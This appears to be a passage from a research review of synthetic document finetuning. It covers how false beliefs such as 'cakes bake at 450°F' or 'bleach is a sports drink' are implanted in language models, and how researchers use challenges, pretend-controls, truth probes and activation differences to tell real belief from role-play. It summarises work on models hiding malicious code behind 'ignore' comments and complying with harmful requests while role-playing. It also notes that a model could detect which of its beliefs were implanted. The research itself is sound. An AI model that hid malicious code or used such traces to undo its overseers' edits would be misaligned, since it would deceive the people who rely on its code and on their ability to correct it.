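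Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared formats. Models trained on a question-and-answer version of their documents recalled the constitution less well than models trained on the documents themselves, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that models usually get knowledge from documents and learn how to use it from conversations. This would explain why documents improved Gemini's recall more, while conversations affected its behaviour more consistently. It would also fit the ICML result, though that study compared facts with opinions.

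Behavioural tests can also make document training look more successful than it was. DeepMind's team found that training on documents sometimes made a model lose the ability to use software tools. If the harmful action in a test requires a tool, this failure can be mistaken for a principled refusal. Starting from a model that hadn't yet had conversational training seemed to help, and the team's final models showed little loss of general ability. Researchers can check for lost tool use by giving the model a harmless task that needs the same tools.

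## Telling belief from role-play: challenges and control prompts

Chat models learn to go along with the premises in their context. If a user asks for a story set in a world where cakes bake at 450°F, the model will write recipes for that world, but this doesn't show that it believes real cakes should be baked that way. A model trained on documents about such cakes could likewise be role-playing when it uses the claim to answer questions in Korean, estimate a repair budget or program a smart oven.

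Acting on a claim doesn't prove that a model believes it, either. Wang and colleagues got a model to hide malicious code behind "ignore" comments both by training it on a false claim about those comments and by just stating the claim in the system prompt.

Role-play here means that the model's answer depends on a part it is playing and would change outside that part, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Researchers therefore try to get the model to drop the part by telling it to doubt itself, showing it evidence, or making the false answer harmful.

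### Telling the model to doubt itself

Slocum and colleagues asked the models their open-ended questions under three kinds of pressure. In the first, a system prompt tells the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In the second, the model reads a text that states the claim and must identify what is false in it. The third is a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which tries to find contradictions and talk the model out of the claim.

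| Challenge | SDF models | Models with a system prompt arguing for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about false training | Belief fell slightly, though some egregious claims gave way | Belief fell substantially |
| Criticising a text | Usually missed the falsehood, except in the least plausible claims | Corrected the falsehood in the published example |
| Debate | Kept most claims and often argued back | Often abandoned the claim |

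Models edited with AlphaEdit also did badly under pressure, but they had shown less belief to begin with.

Kansas voters rejected an abortion amendment in 2022, but the implanted claim is that they passed it by 52% to 48%. In the transcripts, the SDF model still answered after the warning that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information". The prompted and edited models both answered that voters had rejected it, although the edited model first stated that it was "not bound by any finetuning".

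When asked to criticise a text about the vote, the SDF model identified the legal status of a six-week abortion ban as an error, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Given the same request, the prompted model gave the real result, with 59% against. Its knowledge of the vote was evidently intact, and a simple request was enough to elicit it.

Slocum and colleagues gave the model a text containing a falsehood and told it either that it had written the text itself or that another model had. In some cases, it found the falsehood more easily when told that another model was the author. Some of what looks like firm belief may therefore be reluctance to contradict an earlier answer.

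The debate is a weaker test of belief than it seems. In the Kansas transcript, Claude argues that a four-point margin is too narrow to have triggered an immediate ban. But an amendment that passes narrowly still passes, so the SDF model had no good reason to change its answer. The prompted model apologised and called its own account problematic, but never said that the amendment had failed. Conceding in a debate like this may be little more than politeness.

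Slocum and colleagues tried several other challenges:

- They pointed out established facts that contradicted the claim. The SDF models usually found some vague way to accept both.
- They told the models that some of their recent answers had supported a false belief, and that they should question even what they deeply believed. Belief fell slightly in the SDF models and much more in the prompted ones.
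- They pasted Anthropic's published description of SDF into the system prompt, which made no difference.
- They surrounded the question with up to ten distracting clauses, which also made no difference.

A model that was knowingly pretending to hold a belief might be able to name that belief. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. The models trained with the document tag and ordinary web pages could rarely say. Some models trained on the synthetic documents alone named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told the information was true, so they were apparently naming whatever was most salient rather than something they had marked as false. This is only modest evidence against role-play, because a model may be unable to report what its training did.

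Wang and colleagues also found that telling the model it had learned something true, and should answer accordingly, raised its score on Generative Distinguish, the test that shows it both accounts. Telling it that it had learned something false slightly lowered the score. A model that was unsure might reasonably treat the reassurance as evidence, but the result also fits a model that gives whichever answer the prompt seems to favour.

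### Showing the model the truth

Evidence reduces models' belief in implanted claims more than warnings or arguments do. In a mild test, Wang and colleagues put the true account in the system prompt, which had little effect except on multiple-choice answers. In a stronger test, Slocum and colleagues put the model in a fictional agent setting where a web search returned the true account, and belief in the implanted claim fell substantially.

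The SDF models' shift towards the truth may not mean that they were role-playing. Slocum and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving the untrained model a web search that returned the false account. For most types of claim, it moved towards the falsehood about as far as the SDF models had moved towards the truth. The untrained model's original answer that cakes bake at 350°F was not role-play. That answer changed because models defer to authoritative text, and the SDF models' answers may have changed for the same reason.

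The source of the evidence matters too. The same account had the least effect in the system prompt, more when a user presented it confidently, and the most when it came from a web search. The effect of search results is a practical problem for anyone who wants an implanted belief to last in an agent with internet access, whether or not the belief is genuine.

The push-back test that Sutradhar and Roger used consists of two messages insisting that the model is wrong, without giving any evidence. A model that gives in may just be going along with the user. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often the original model defends a true fact against the same two messages.

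### Giving it longer to think

Longer reasoning hardly changed Qwen3-32B's answers about egregious, subtle or before-cutoff claims. If the false answers were careless, more reasoning should have reduced them. Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of lengthening the reasoning: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself.

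Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, and that future training might. The test gives little evidence about whether a model is role-playing, since a model can also reason at length in character.

### An untrained model told to pretend

In most of these comparisons, the prompted model had a system prompt arguing that the claim was true. A more demanding control is to tell an untrained model that the claim is false and ask it to pretend it is true. A researcher trying to replicate Wang and colleagues' results used this control, and the outcome is a serious problem for their tests.

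The replication used the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. The sugar actually helps preserve it. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 synthetic documents, with three passes through the set, and wrote 50 questions for each of the four standard tests. The table compares this model with versions of Llama that weren't trained on the documents.

| Version of Llama | Agreement with the honey claim |
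|---|---|
| Untrained, no prompt | Almost always 0% |
| Trained on the documents | Roughly 50% to 80%, depending on the test |
| Untrained, claim stated in the system prompt | Low, except on MCQ Knowledge |
| Untrained, with ten examples of going along with an obvious falsehood | Higher than the trained model on all four tests |
| Untrained, told to pretend | 100% on all four tests |

The fourth row used example answers that accepted absurd premises, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. Ten examples based on common misconceptions had helped much less. The absurd examples probably made it clearer that the task was to play along, and the final prompt included that instruction explicitly.

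The researcher then combined the instruction to pretend with two of Wang and colleagues' stress tests (the warning about false training and the true account in the system prompt). The score stayed at or near 100% in both, so a model that plainly didn't believe the claim had passed every test it was given.

One reply is that a test can be sound even if a model told to pretend can pass it, because nobody tells an SDF model to pretend, and models usually answer a direct question with what they take to be true. The researcher accepts this for models in ordinary use, but not for developing new ways of implanting beliefs. Models sometimes play along when flatly told something absurd, so someone who tries twenty methods and keeps the highest-scoring one could end up choosing the method that best teaches the model to pretend.

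### Would it tell someone to drink bleach?

To tell belief from role-play, the researcher proposed asking questions where a false answer would hurt someone. Chat models learn to avoid harming users, so a model that was only playing along should stop, while one that believed the claim would still give the false answer because it would not recognise the harm.

The new claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces the electrolytes lost in sweat. After training Llama on documents about this, the researcher asked questions in which a user clearly planned to drink undiluted bleach. The trained model should have endorsed the plan, and the pretending model should have refused. Instead, all versions scored low, with the pretending model highest at 20%.

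The researcher considered three explanations: no model could score well on such questions, SDF doesn't produce real belief, or the model had too little training for such an extreme claim. The last seemed most likely.

A commenter who had worked on SDF experiments thought the implant was weak, because the bleach model also scored very low on ordinary open-ended questions and Generative Distinguish. Claude had been unwilling to write the documents, so the researcher had used a Qwen model, and some of its documents may have left out the claim or contradicted it. If so, the experiment couldn't show how a model that believed the claim would behave. The commenter suggested filtering the documents, or implanting a claim that is harmless by itself but dangerous when combined with something else. For example, a model that believed uranium was lighter than air might say it was safe to jump off a building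 on a uranium surfboard.

A later observation also weakened the idea that a harmful answer shows belief. The researcher gave the reasoning model R1 a prompt about a fictional situation involving Claude, and R1 went along with a harmful request. It did so even when a tag marked the situation as fictional and R1 acknowledged this in its reasoning. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests while role-playing, so a harmful answer is not proof of belief unless the same model refuses to give it when pretending.

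### Which later tests answer the objection

Slocum and colleagues put models in scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, and compared SDF models with the original model told to pretend the claim was true. On subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, the pretending model agreed with the claim much less often than the SDF models did. This is the best behavioural evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to role-play. However, they don't report the same gap for egregious claims, which a model seems most likely to treat as role-play.

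Slocum and colleagues also repeated the pretend control with an added instruction for the model to examine its own reasoning. The pretending model did well on ordinary open-ended questions and MCQ Distinguish, but its score dropped under this instruction. Because the SDF models kept most of their claims under such instructions, Slocum and colleagues conclude that these models are not simply pretending.

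This seems to contradict the honey replication, where the pretending model kept its near-perfect score after a similar warning. Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and almost the same instruction to pretend. But the instructions to pretend and to be sceptical conflict, and small differences in wording could decide which one the model follows. In their usual warning, Slocum and colleagues ask what the model "actually" believes, which is close to telling it to stop pretending. The honey result is also based on a single claim.

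Unlike a model prompted to pretend, an SDF model has no role-play instruction in its prompt that a warning could override. If training had taught it to role-play all the time, it might continue despite the warning. The scrutiny test therefore rules out pretence caused by a prompt, but not pretence learned in training.

In a third experiment, which comes closer to that possibility, Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that supported the false claim, under a system prompt saying that the claim was false and that the model must pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the models no longer showed the belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the models had stored what they learned as part of a role, without changing their ordinary knowledge. If ordinary SDF worked the same way, models should not express the belief in ordinary conversation either, but they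 do.

The argument has a gap. In this experiment, the researchers could remove the prompt that came with the role, but if the model had learned a role without such a cue, there would be nothing to remove. The effect was also weaker with documents, where an instruction to pretend at the top of each one fully prevented belief only for egregious claims.

The remaining tests don't answer the objection. Prompted models also did well on translated questions, indirect consequences and practical tasks. SDF models did behave differently from prompted ones in the debate and when asked for criticism, but the published comparison uses a prompt that argues for the claim, which is an easier control than an instruction to pretend.

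### Documents about what Qwen3 believes

Another study, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, used SDF to create a case where belief and role-play should give different answers. It trained the model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes a particular claim, which is false. The model should then give the true answer if it uses everything it knows, but the false one if it predicts what the character called Qwen3 would say.

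Pyruvate dehydrogenase, a group of enzymes, needs lipoic acid to work. One set of documents said that Qwen3 wrongly believes the enzymes work without it. The researchers then asked the model eight questions about the chemistry and eight about Qwen's supposed error, under system prompts that gave the model different names.

When the prompt included "You are Qwen3", the model gave the false answer moderately often. In one reply, it said the enzymes work without lipoic acid and made up an alternative mechanism. When told it was Claude, it said the enzymes cannot work without lipoic acid. Under either name, it reported that Qwen models get this wrong. It gave the false answer most often when explicitly told to role-play as Qwen.

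The model gave false answers much less often when they could hurt the user. In one case, the documents said that Qwen3 believes nickel carbonyl, a highly toxic compound, forms only under industrial conditions. In fact, it can form at room temperature. Claims about diethyl ether, hydrofluoric acid and eating laundry pods also had little effect under the Qwen name.

When the researchers put a sample of the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, the model accepted that Qwen had the misconception but never adopted it. In this set-up, which the researchers acknowledge was crude, a user sent the model a batch of documents about its own odd behaviour and then asked a question on the same subject.

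The pattern has exceptions. The model hardly adopted a harmless claim about haemoglobin. It repeated the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the name Claude as under the name Qwen, but that misconception was already common in its original training data. Written reasoning also slowed the effect, with false answers taking more than 3,000 training steps to reach the level they reached within 500 steps without it.

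The researchers had expected a stronger effect and regard the result as mostly negative. They also doubt the result shows that the model is predicting a character. "You are Qwen3" may implicitly instruct the model to behave as the documents describe, which would make this ordinary role-play. To check, they propose training the model to think of itself as Qwen and then testing it without a system prompt. The harmful claims may also have been less plausible than the harmless ones, though they think this is unlikely to explain the difference.

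### Reading answers as belief

Whichever explanation is right, the lipoic acid answers would count towards a belief rate, because the model stated the false claim in its own voice, with supporting detail and no mention of a prompt. Yet its training documents had said the claim was false, and changing the name in the system prompt could reverse the answer. A belief rate measured under a single system prompt can't separate answers like these from a belief that the model holds under any name.

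Ordinary SDF documents make a claim about cakes, not about what a particular model thinks of cakes, so if the cake model believes the claim, it should answer 450°F whether the prompt calls it Llama, Claude or nothing at all. Varying the name would be an easy check to add. It would be more informative alongside a harmful scenario and a pretending control, because a model that plays the same role under every name would also pass the name test.

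These problems also apply to beliefs that were not implanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that checking whether SDF has worked is essentially the same problem as checking whether any model holds a particular belief. How much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its subject than on how the model acquired it. For example, a model's original answer of 350°F might also change under some prompts.

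The distinction between belief and role-play becomes doubtful if a model keeps up the role consistently enough. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on the philosopher David Chalmers to separate a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it, or become the character. Under the behavioural definition, a model that kept to 450°F under every name, challenge and penalty would count as believing it, even if it had begun by pretending. Sutradhar and Roger examined their model's activations partly because behaviour alone can't rule out role-play.

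## What the model's internal activations show

A model that only answers as if an implanted claim were true might still process it differently from claims it believes. As a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these activations and check whether an implanted claim looks more like statements the model believes or more like statements it rejects, even if the model's answers don't show the difference.

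### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers have the model read a few hundred simple statements, some true and some false, and record its activations at one layer, usually near the middle. The simplest kind of probe is the difference between two averages:

w = (mean activation on true statements) − (mean activation on false statements)

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. If true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2), w would be (2, −1). To score a statement, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in w and adds the results. The true average scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and the false average scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so a natural dividing line is 2.5, halfway between them. If "cakes bake at 450°F" had activations of (1.2, 1.8) before training and (2.8, 1.1) afterwards, its score would rise from 0.6 to 4.5,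 and the probe would now classify it as true.

Wang and colleagues used probes because their behavioural tests disagreed about claims such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They hoped that activations would depend less on how the question was asked. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they built a probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe then classified statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger with an average accuracy of 95%, so it was detecting something more general than correct translation.

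### Implanted claims mostly look true

To test the implanted claims, Wang and colleagues joined each of their MCQ Distinguish questions to each of its two answers, making one statement that fits the implanted claim and one that fits the reference claim. After SDF, the probe classified many of the implanted statements as true and many of the reference statements as false. The result was the same for Llama 3.3 70B, with a probe built from a different set of statements.

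Slocum and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B with stricter scoring. A pair of statements counted towards the belief rate only if the probe classified the false implanted statement as true and the true reference statement as false. They built the probe from 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. SDF models scored high on most claims, though not on the most egregious ones. For most claims, then, training had changed how the model represented both statements, rather than only adding the implanted one.

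But models with only a system prompt arguing for the claim also passed. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and these models often gave up their claims when challenged. So the probe seems to detect whether a statement fits what the model is currently treating as true, which a prompt can change for the length of a conversation. With multiple-choice questions, it may also partly detect whether the model would have picked that answer.

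The probe is more informative when combined with a challenge. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training, the probe's readings fell further for prompted models than for SDF models. The models' answers had shown the same pattern.

Probe results also depend on the format of the text. Slocum and colleagues applied their probe to short conversations in which a user asks for the law of gravity and the assistant gives either the true or the false version. The SDF models' scores were more moderate, while even the original model often scored as agreeing with the false version. The probe probably worked less well on conversations because the researchers had built it from multiple-choice questions.

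### A probe designed to find the difference

A general probe can classify an implanted claim as true even if the claim differs from genuine knowledge in some other way. Slocum and colleagues built an "adversarial probe" to find any such difference. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, because they had to implant many claims at once, and gathered 60 topics in three groups.

| Group of 20 topics | In the training documents? | Purpose |
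|---|---|---|
| False claims | Yes | Examples of implanted falsehoods for the probe to learn from |
| True claims | Yes | Keep the probe from treating everything in the documents as false |
| Claims left alone | No | Check that the probe still recognises the model's ordinary knowledge |

The same pipeline generated 40,000 documents for each implanted claim, true or false. To save computation, the researchers left out the ordinary web pages they usually mixed in.

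They then labelled statements on every topic by whether they were really true, trained a linear probe on 59 topics, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. A general probe is trained only on ordinary truths and falsehoods. When the left-out topic is an implanted falsehood, this probe is also trained on the 19 other implanted falsehoods, each labelled as false, so it can use anything they have in common. If it still classifies the left-out falsehood as true, then whatever distinguishes the others from true statements is not enough to identify this one as false.

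The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and only two of the five about events before the cutoff.

The after-cutoff result is not very surprising, since the model had no contrary knowledge that could appear in its activations. The three before-cutoff claims that escaped detection are stronger evidence, though a model this small may have known little about some of these events. One of the five claims, for example, is that Jedek, a language spoken in Malaysia, became extinct in 2022.

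A more flexible classifier might still detect a claim that the probe misses, because the probe draws only a single straight dividing line through the activations at one layer.

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the implanted true claims, which let the probe use any sign that a claim came from synthetic documents. The probe detected more of the before-cutoff claims, although it still often classified two of them as true, and it still failed to detect the after-cutoff claims. So the documents leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to truth. They point out that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF might use such traces to work out which of its beliefs were implanted.

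### Different need not mean disbelieved

The adversarial probe shows that most implanted falsehoods differ from genuine knowledge, but not how they differ. To find out, Slocum and colleagues built another adversarial probe on the same model, using the difference-of-means method. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of text, and examined the 20 features that best matched the new probe's direction.

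Some of these features are what you would expect a truth probe to pick up. One feature linked to falsehood responds to false statements about geography and history, such as that Toronto is the capital of Canada, and another responds to conspiracy theories. But two features linked to truth respond to what is normal. One responds to typical data as opposed to outliers, and the other to cautious or traditional choices.

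The probe can probably tell the implanted falsehoods apart because of how the documents are written. Words expressing surprise are much more common in them than in ordinary web text, presumably because the writing model presents an odd claim as an unexpected discovery. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up on this difference. The implanted true claims may not control for it, since the writing model would probably describe a true claim as surprising less often.

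In conversation, too, the trained models could rarely identify the false information they had learned, but they often named the implanted claim when Slocum and colleagues asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs.

None of this implies that the model disbelieves the claim, since a person can find it surprising that sharks are older than trees and still believe it. If surprise explains the probe's success, training on documents that state the claim matter-of-factly should make the claim harder to detect.

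Another feature, which is harder to dismiss, responds to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone tried to hit a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. The probe links this feature to falsehood, so the model may represent some implanted claims partly as premises to reason from, which is close to role-play. However, the feature ranked only fourteenth of the 20, and Slocum and colleagues chose and interpreted the features by hand.

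### True and false statements move closer together

Training on a false claim may also change how a model represents truths that have nothing to do with it. The probe study of two small Llama 3 models, which measured spread to related statements, also included 40 plainly true or false ones, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table gives their average scores in the 8-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. (Small mismatches are due to rounding.)

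| Training data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Bad baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| New dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Control: factually neutral dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Control: truthful conversations with an assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Control: mathematical reasoning | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

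Finetuning on each of the three false claims narrowed the gap, but finetuning on either of the two sets of conversations left it unchanged. The researcher concluded that exposure to false claims makes truth and falsehood harder to separate.

The mathematics control complicates that conclusion because it narrowed the gap more than the baking documents did, even though it was not meant to teach anything false. The researcher suggests that changing the subject matter can also affect how a model represents truth. The number of documents may matter too, since the gap narrowed most for arithmetic, the claim with the most documents, and least for baking, which had the fewest.

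In the larger model, nearly all of the narrowing came from true statements scoring lower. In the 3-billion-parameter model, scores for true statements hardly changed, but the average for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. That looks more like a general increase in credulity, similar to Sutradhar and Roger's finding that SDF made models more likely to call invented things real.

The gap was still narrower when the researcher built new probes after training. Training can shift the direction that separates true from false, so an old probe might fit the newly trained model badly, but the new probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the old ones.

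After training, the larger model's probe score for the implanted claim that arithmetic depends on location was 0.94, while its average for plain truths was only 0.70. The dwarf planet claim also scored higher than the plain truths, and the baking advice scored much lower. If the probe measured only belief, these scores would mean the model believes more strongly that sums vary from place to place than that the Great Wall is in China. It seems more likely that the score also reflects how often a claim appeared in the model's recent training data.

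### Looking for the word "false"

A truth probe needs labelled examples, and may pick up on any incidental difference between the true and false ones. Sutradhar and Roger instead translated activations into words and looked for words such as "false".

A language model chooses its next word from the activations at its final layer. Applying that last step directly to an earlier layer gives a rough idea of which words the model is heading towards, but earlier layers don't represent words in quite the same way. The Jacobian lens, developed by other researchers, corrects for this with a matrix for each layer:

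estimated final activations = J × (activations at this layer)

The matrix J approximates how much each number at the final layer would change if each number at the earlier layer changed slightly. The model's output step then turns the estimate into words. Sutradhar and Roger fitted one lens on the original Qwen3-8B using general text. They then measured how strongly certain words appeared in the middle layers as a model processed each word of an answer. These included "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "mistaken", and the Chinese terms that Qwen tends to use.

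These words appeared much more strongly when the original model had a false claim in its prompt than when the prompt was empty. In an ordinary SDF model, they appeared for false claims it hadn't been trained on, but not for the implanted claim. This control shows that SDF on one claim had not simply removed the model's ability to register falsehood.

Sutradhar and Roger trained the prompt-conditioned model to adopt any claim they put in a tag. Its activations showed almost no sign of falsehood for tagged claims, including claims it had never trained on. The same was true after reinforcement learning. When they put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the sign of falsehood was also weaker than in the original model, though not as weak as with the tag. Some of the effect may therefore come from a greater tendency to accept any statement in the prompt.

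The comparison depends partly on who wrote the text, because a model may represent answers as more false if it would never have written them. The original model wouldn't produce answers that treated the claim as true, so Sutradhar and Roger had it read the prompt-conditioned model's answers. But they got similar results when the models read only the prompt, so authorship can't explain the whole difference.

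The lens is most useful after the reinforcement learning stage, because that stage may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag. The training didn't reward the model for keeping "false" out of its middle layers. If the model internally treated the claim as false but didn't show this in its answers, the lens would have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

However, a search for words for falsehood might miss a model that treats the claim as a premise. Its activations might instead translate into "fictional", "suppose" or "according to the prompt". The hypothetical-scenario feature in Slocum and colleagues' analysis makes this a real possibility. Researchers could compare the trained model with the original model, instructed to pretend that the claim is true. If words for falsehood disappeared in the original model too, the lens would be no better than a standard truth probe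 at separating belief from role-play.

The lens and the adversarial probe also seem to give conflicting results for ordinary SDF because they test for different things. The probe can use any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge, including a tone of surprise, while the lens detects only words that mean "false". The probe can therefore distinguish an implanted claim from genuine knowledge even if the model does not represent the claim as false.

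### Traces of the topic in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that when a model is finetuned on a single topic, its activations show traces of that topic even while it reads unrelated text. They studied 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

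They ran each finetuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the training topic. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations at the middle layer:

δ = average of (finetuned activation − original activation)

They then used the model itself to translate δ into words. At the most revealing of the five positions for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training topic. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, the top words included "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". Adding δ to a model's activations while it wrote also steered its text towards the training topic. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model started writing a text headed "Cake Baking Method".

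The researchers asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained on, to measure how much δ reveals. GPT-5 identified the broad topic for 91% of the models when it had δ's words and some of the altered outputs and could ask the models five questions. Without δ, it identified the topic for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by treating any text as being about cakes from the first word. They tested this on three small models by replacing the part of the activations that lies along δ with the original model's values. All three models then predicted the training documents less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, so the overfitting had made those predictions worse. The third, the Gemma model, predicted ordinary text slightly worse, but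 by about as much as when they replaced an unrelated part of its activations.

Genuine knowledge doesn't normally have this effect. A model can know that cakes bake at 350°F without its activations being biased towards cakes in the opening words of every text, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of such a bias after broad training on conversation. In this respect, a model trained with narrow SDF holds the implanted claim differently from its other knowledge, even if a truth probe classifies both as true.

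This kind of over-training may also explain why models trained only on synthetic documents bring up the documents' claims in unrelated answers. Mixing in ordinary web text removes most of the trace. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened it considerably. With equal numbers, the ratio Slocum and colleagues normally use, the GPT-5 investigator on average identified no more than the broad topic. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, one web page for every ten synthetic documents was enough to remove the trace, but belief in the implanted claims also fell, even though the number of synthetic documents stayed at 40,000. The belief tests may have partly measured that model's tendency to bring up the topic.

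Slocum and colleagues examined the same kind of trace in Qwen3-1.7B and found a way to weaken it with less loss of belief. Using fewer synthetic documents weakened both the trace and the belief, but using 8,000 documents with extra web text weakened the trace and preserved the belief, though it took much more computation. The trace is not evidence of disbelief, since 40,000 documents that correctly gave 350°F would presumably leave one too.

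## Which features of the documents make a claim transfer

Mixing web pages into the training data changes both how a model uses a claim and the traces the claim leaves in its activations. Researchers have also varied other features of the training texts, such as how consistent they are, whom they cite and how much they differ from each other. These experiments are the most relevant to memorisation because they show what training text a model needs before it can use a claim in a new context.

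### Keeping the claim out of unrelated answers

Slocum and colleagues compared three sets of training data: the synthetic documents alone, the documents with an equal number of web pages, and the documents with both the web pages and the masked tag. They asked the trained models questions that were more or less closely related to the implanted claim, and counted every answer that mentioned the claim's subject, even if the details didn't match.

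A model trained on the claim about the ALS drug Relyvrio might reasonably mention the drug if a user asked how the US regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases. But when a user asked for help with emotionally moving committee scenes for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model wrote a scene in which a doctor whose sister died of ALS reviews Relyvrio's trial results.

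Models trained on the documents alone mentioned the implanted subject much more often than the original model. Adding web pages reduced this, and adding the tag reduced it further, especially on questions far from the subject. The model learns to associate the subject with the tag rather than with all text.

When Slocum and colleagues left the tag unmasked, so that the model was also trained to predict it, belief fell, most clearly on Causal Implications questions and when the model had to compare the two universe contexts. They also tried masking longer openings, such as a summary of the document or its first third, but some of these lowered belief. Another method was to penalise a small Qwen model for departing from the original model's predictions on the web pages, but this needed a very heavy penalty and worked less well than the tag.

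OpenAI's finetuning service trains only on an assistant's replies, so Wang and colleagues used the tag as the user's message and each document as the reply. Training implanted the claims more strongly, but the models lost more of their general ability.

A tag may also protect a model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary SDF caused confusion between real and invented things, and that their prompt-conditioned model, whose tag states the claim, largely avoided this. But its training data also differed in other ways, so the tag may not be the reason.

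Slocum and colleagues found that the tag and web pages had little effect on depth of belief, so stray mentions can explain only part of their models' success on indirect questions.

### What the documents say and who says it

To find out which qualities of a document matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a deliberately poor set. Some documents contradicted the universe context, some barely stated the claim, and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise the documents with a different aim each time. In a second experiment, they changed the sources or the language of their finished documents.

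| Starting documents | Change | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More consistent with the universe context | Large rise |
| Poor | Clearer, more direct statements of the claim | Large rise |
| Poor | More realistic | Much less important |
| Finished | Well-known people and institutions as sources | No difference |
| Finished | Believable invented sources | No difference |
| Finished | No named sources or signs of authority | No difference |
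| Finished | Lay terms in place of technical language | Lower on some tests |

Consistency helps partly because it removes documents that contradict the implanted claim. A cake document that gives 350°F trains the model towards the truth, so correcting it removes a counterexample and adds a supporting example. This also explains why Wang and colleagues' revision step helped less after they fixed the bug they reported in June 2025. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helped, but a second made no difference or slightly lowered belief.

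The more plainly the documents state the answer, the more often the model gives it, as one would expect if it were memorising. But other features matter too. Slocum and colleagues found that, for the same number of training tokens, synthetic documents worked better than expository text that explained the claim without imitating a news article or a syllabus.

The result for sources is more surprising, because earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested that models can learn to trust reliable-looking documents more than others. A person would normally trust a culinary institute more than an anonymous page. But in these experiments every document supported the claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. A fairer test would have a well-known institute recommend 350°F and an unknown blog recommend 450°F, then swap the temperatures.

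Wang and colleagues compared real articles about events after the model's knowledge cutoff with synthetic documents about the same kind of news. They matched the two sets by tokens because the real articles were about twice as long. The synthetic documents taught the model about as well as the real articles, and sometimes better. The experiment used true events, so it doesn't show how real-looking articles would affect belief in something the model has reason to reject.

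### Paraphrases or varied documents

The two main studies of SDF seem to disagree about how much variety matters. On Generative Distinguish, Wang and colleagues' reworded universe contexts worked about as well as their synthetic documents at a million tokens. But Slocum and colleagues concluded that rewording is not enough to make a belief generalise. Their least varied training set, 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, fell short on indirect questions, though not on direct ones.

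The studies agree where their tests are most alike. Paraphrases are enough for a model to recognise a claim or state it when asked directly, but not enough for it to use the claim elsewhere. Paraphrases may also do better on Generative Distinguish because the test's text resembles them.

The amount of training is another possible explanation. A million tokens is only about 2,000 documents, the amount at which Slocum and colleagues found that belief begins to appear. Varied documents may need more text than that to outperform paraphrases. But paraphrases still did about as well as varied documents on direct questions at 20 million tokens, so the kind of test seems to matter more than the amount of training. The main doubt is that direct questions may be too easy at that scale to reveal a difference, since models already answer most of them in line with the claim.

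Variety can matter even for direct questions. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a small set of documents, belief in the claim about "ignore" comments fell. In the experiment on paraphrases, each of the 40,000 texts was worded differently. Together, the results suggest that documents must vary in wording to implant a claim the model resists, and in kind for the model to apply that claim to other subjects.

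Researchers could separate the two explanations by training four models, one on paraphrases and one on varied documents at both one million and 20 million tokens, and giving each model both kinds of test.

### Why rewording makes a fact easier to retrieve

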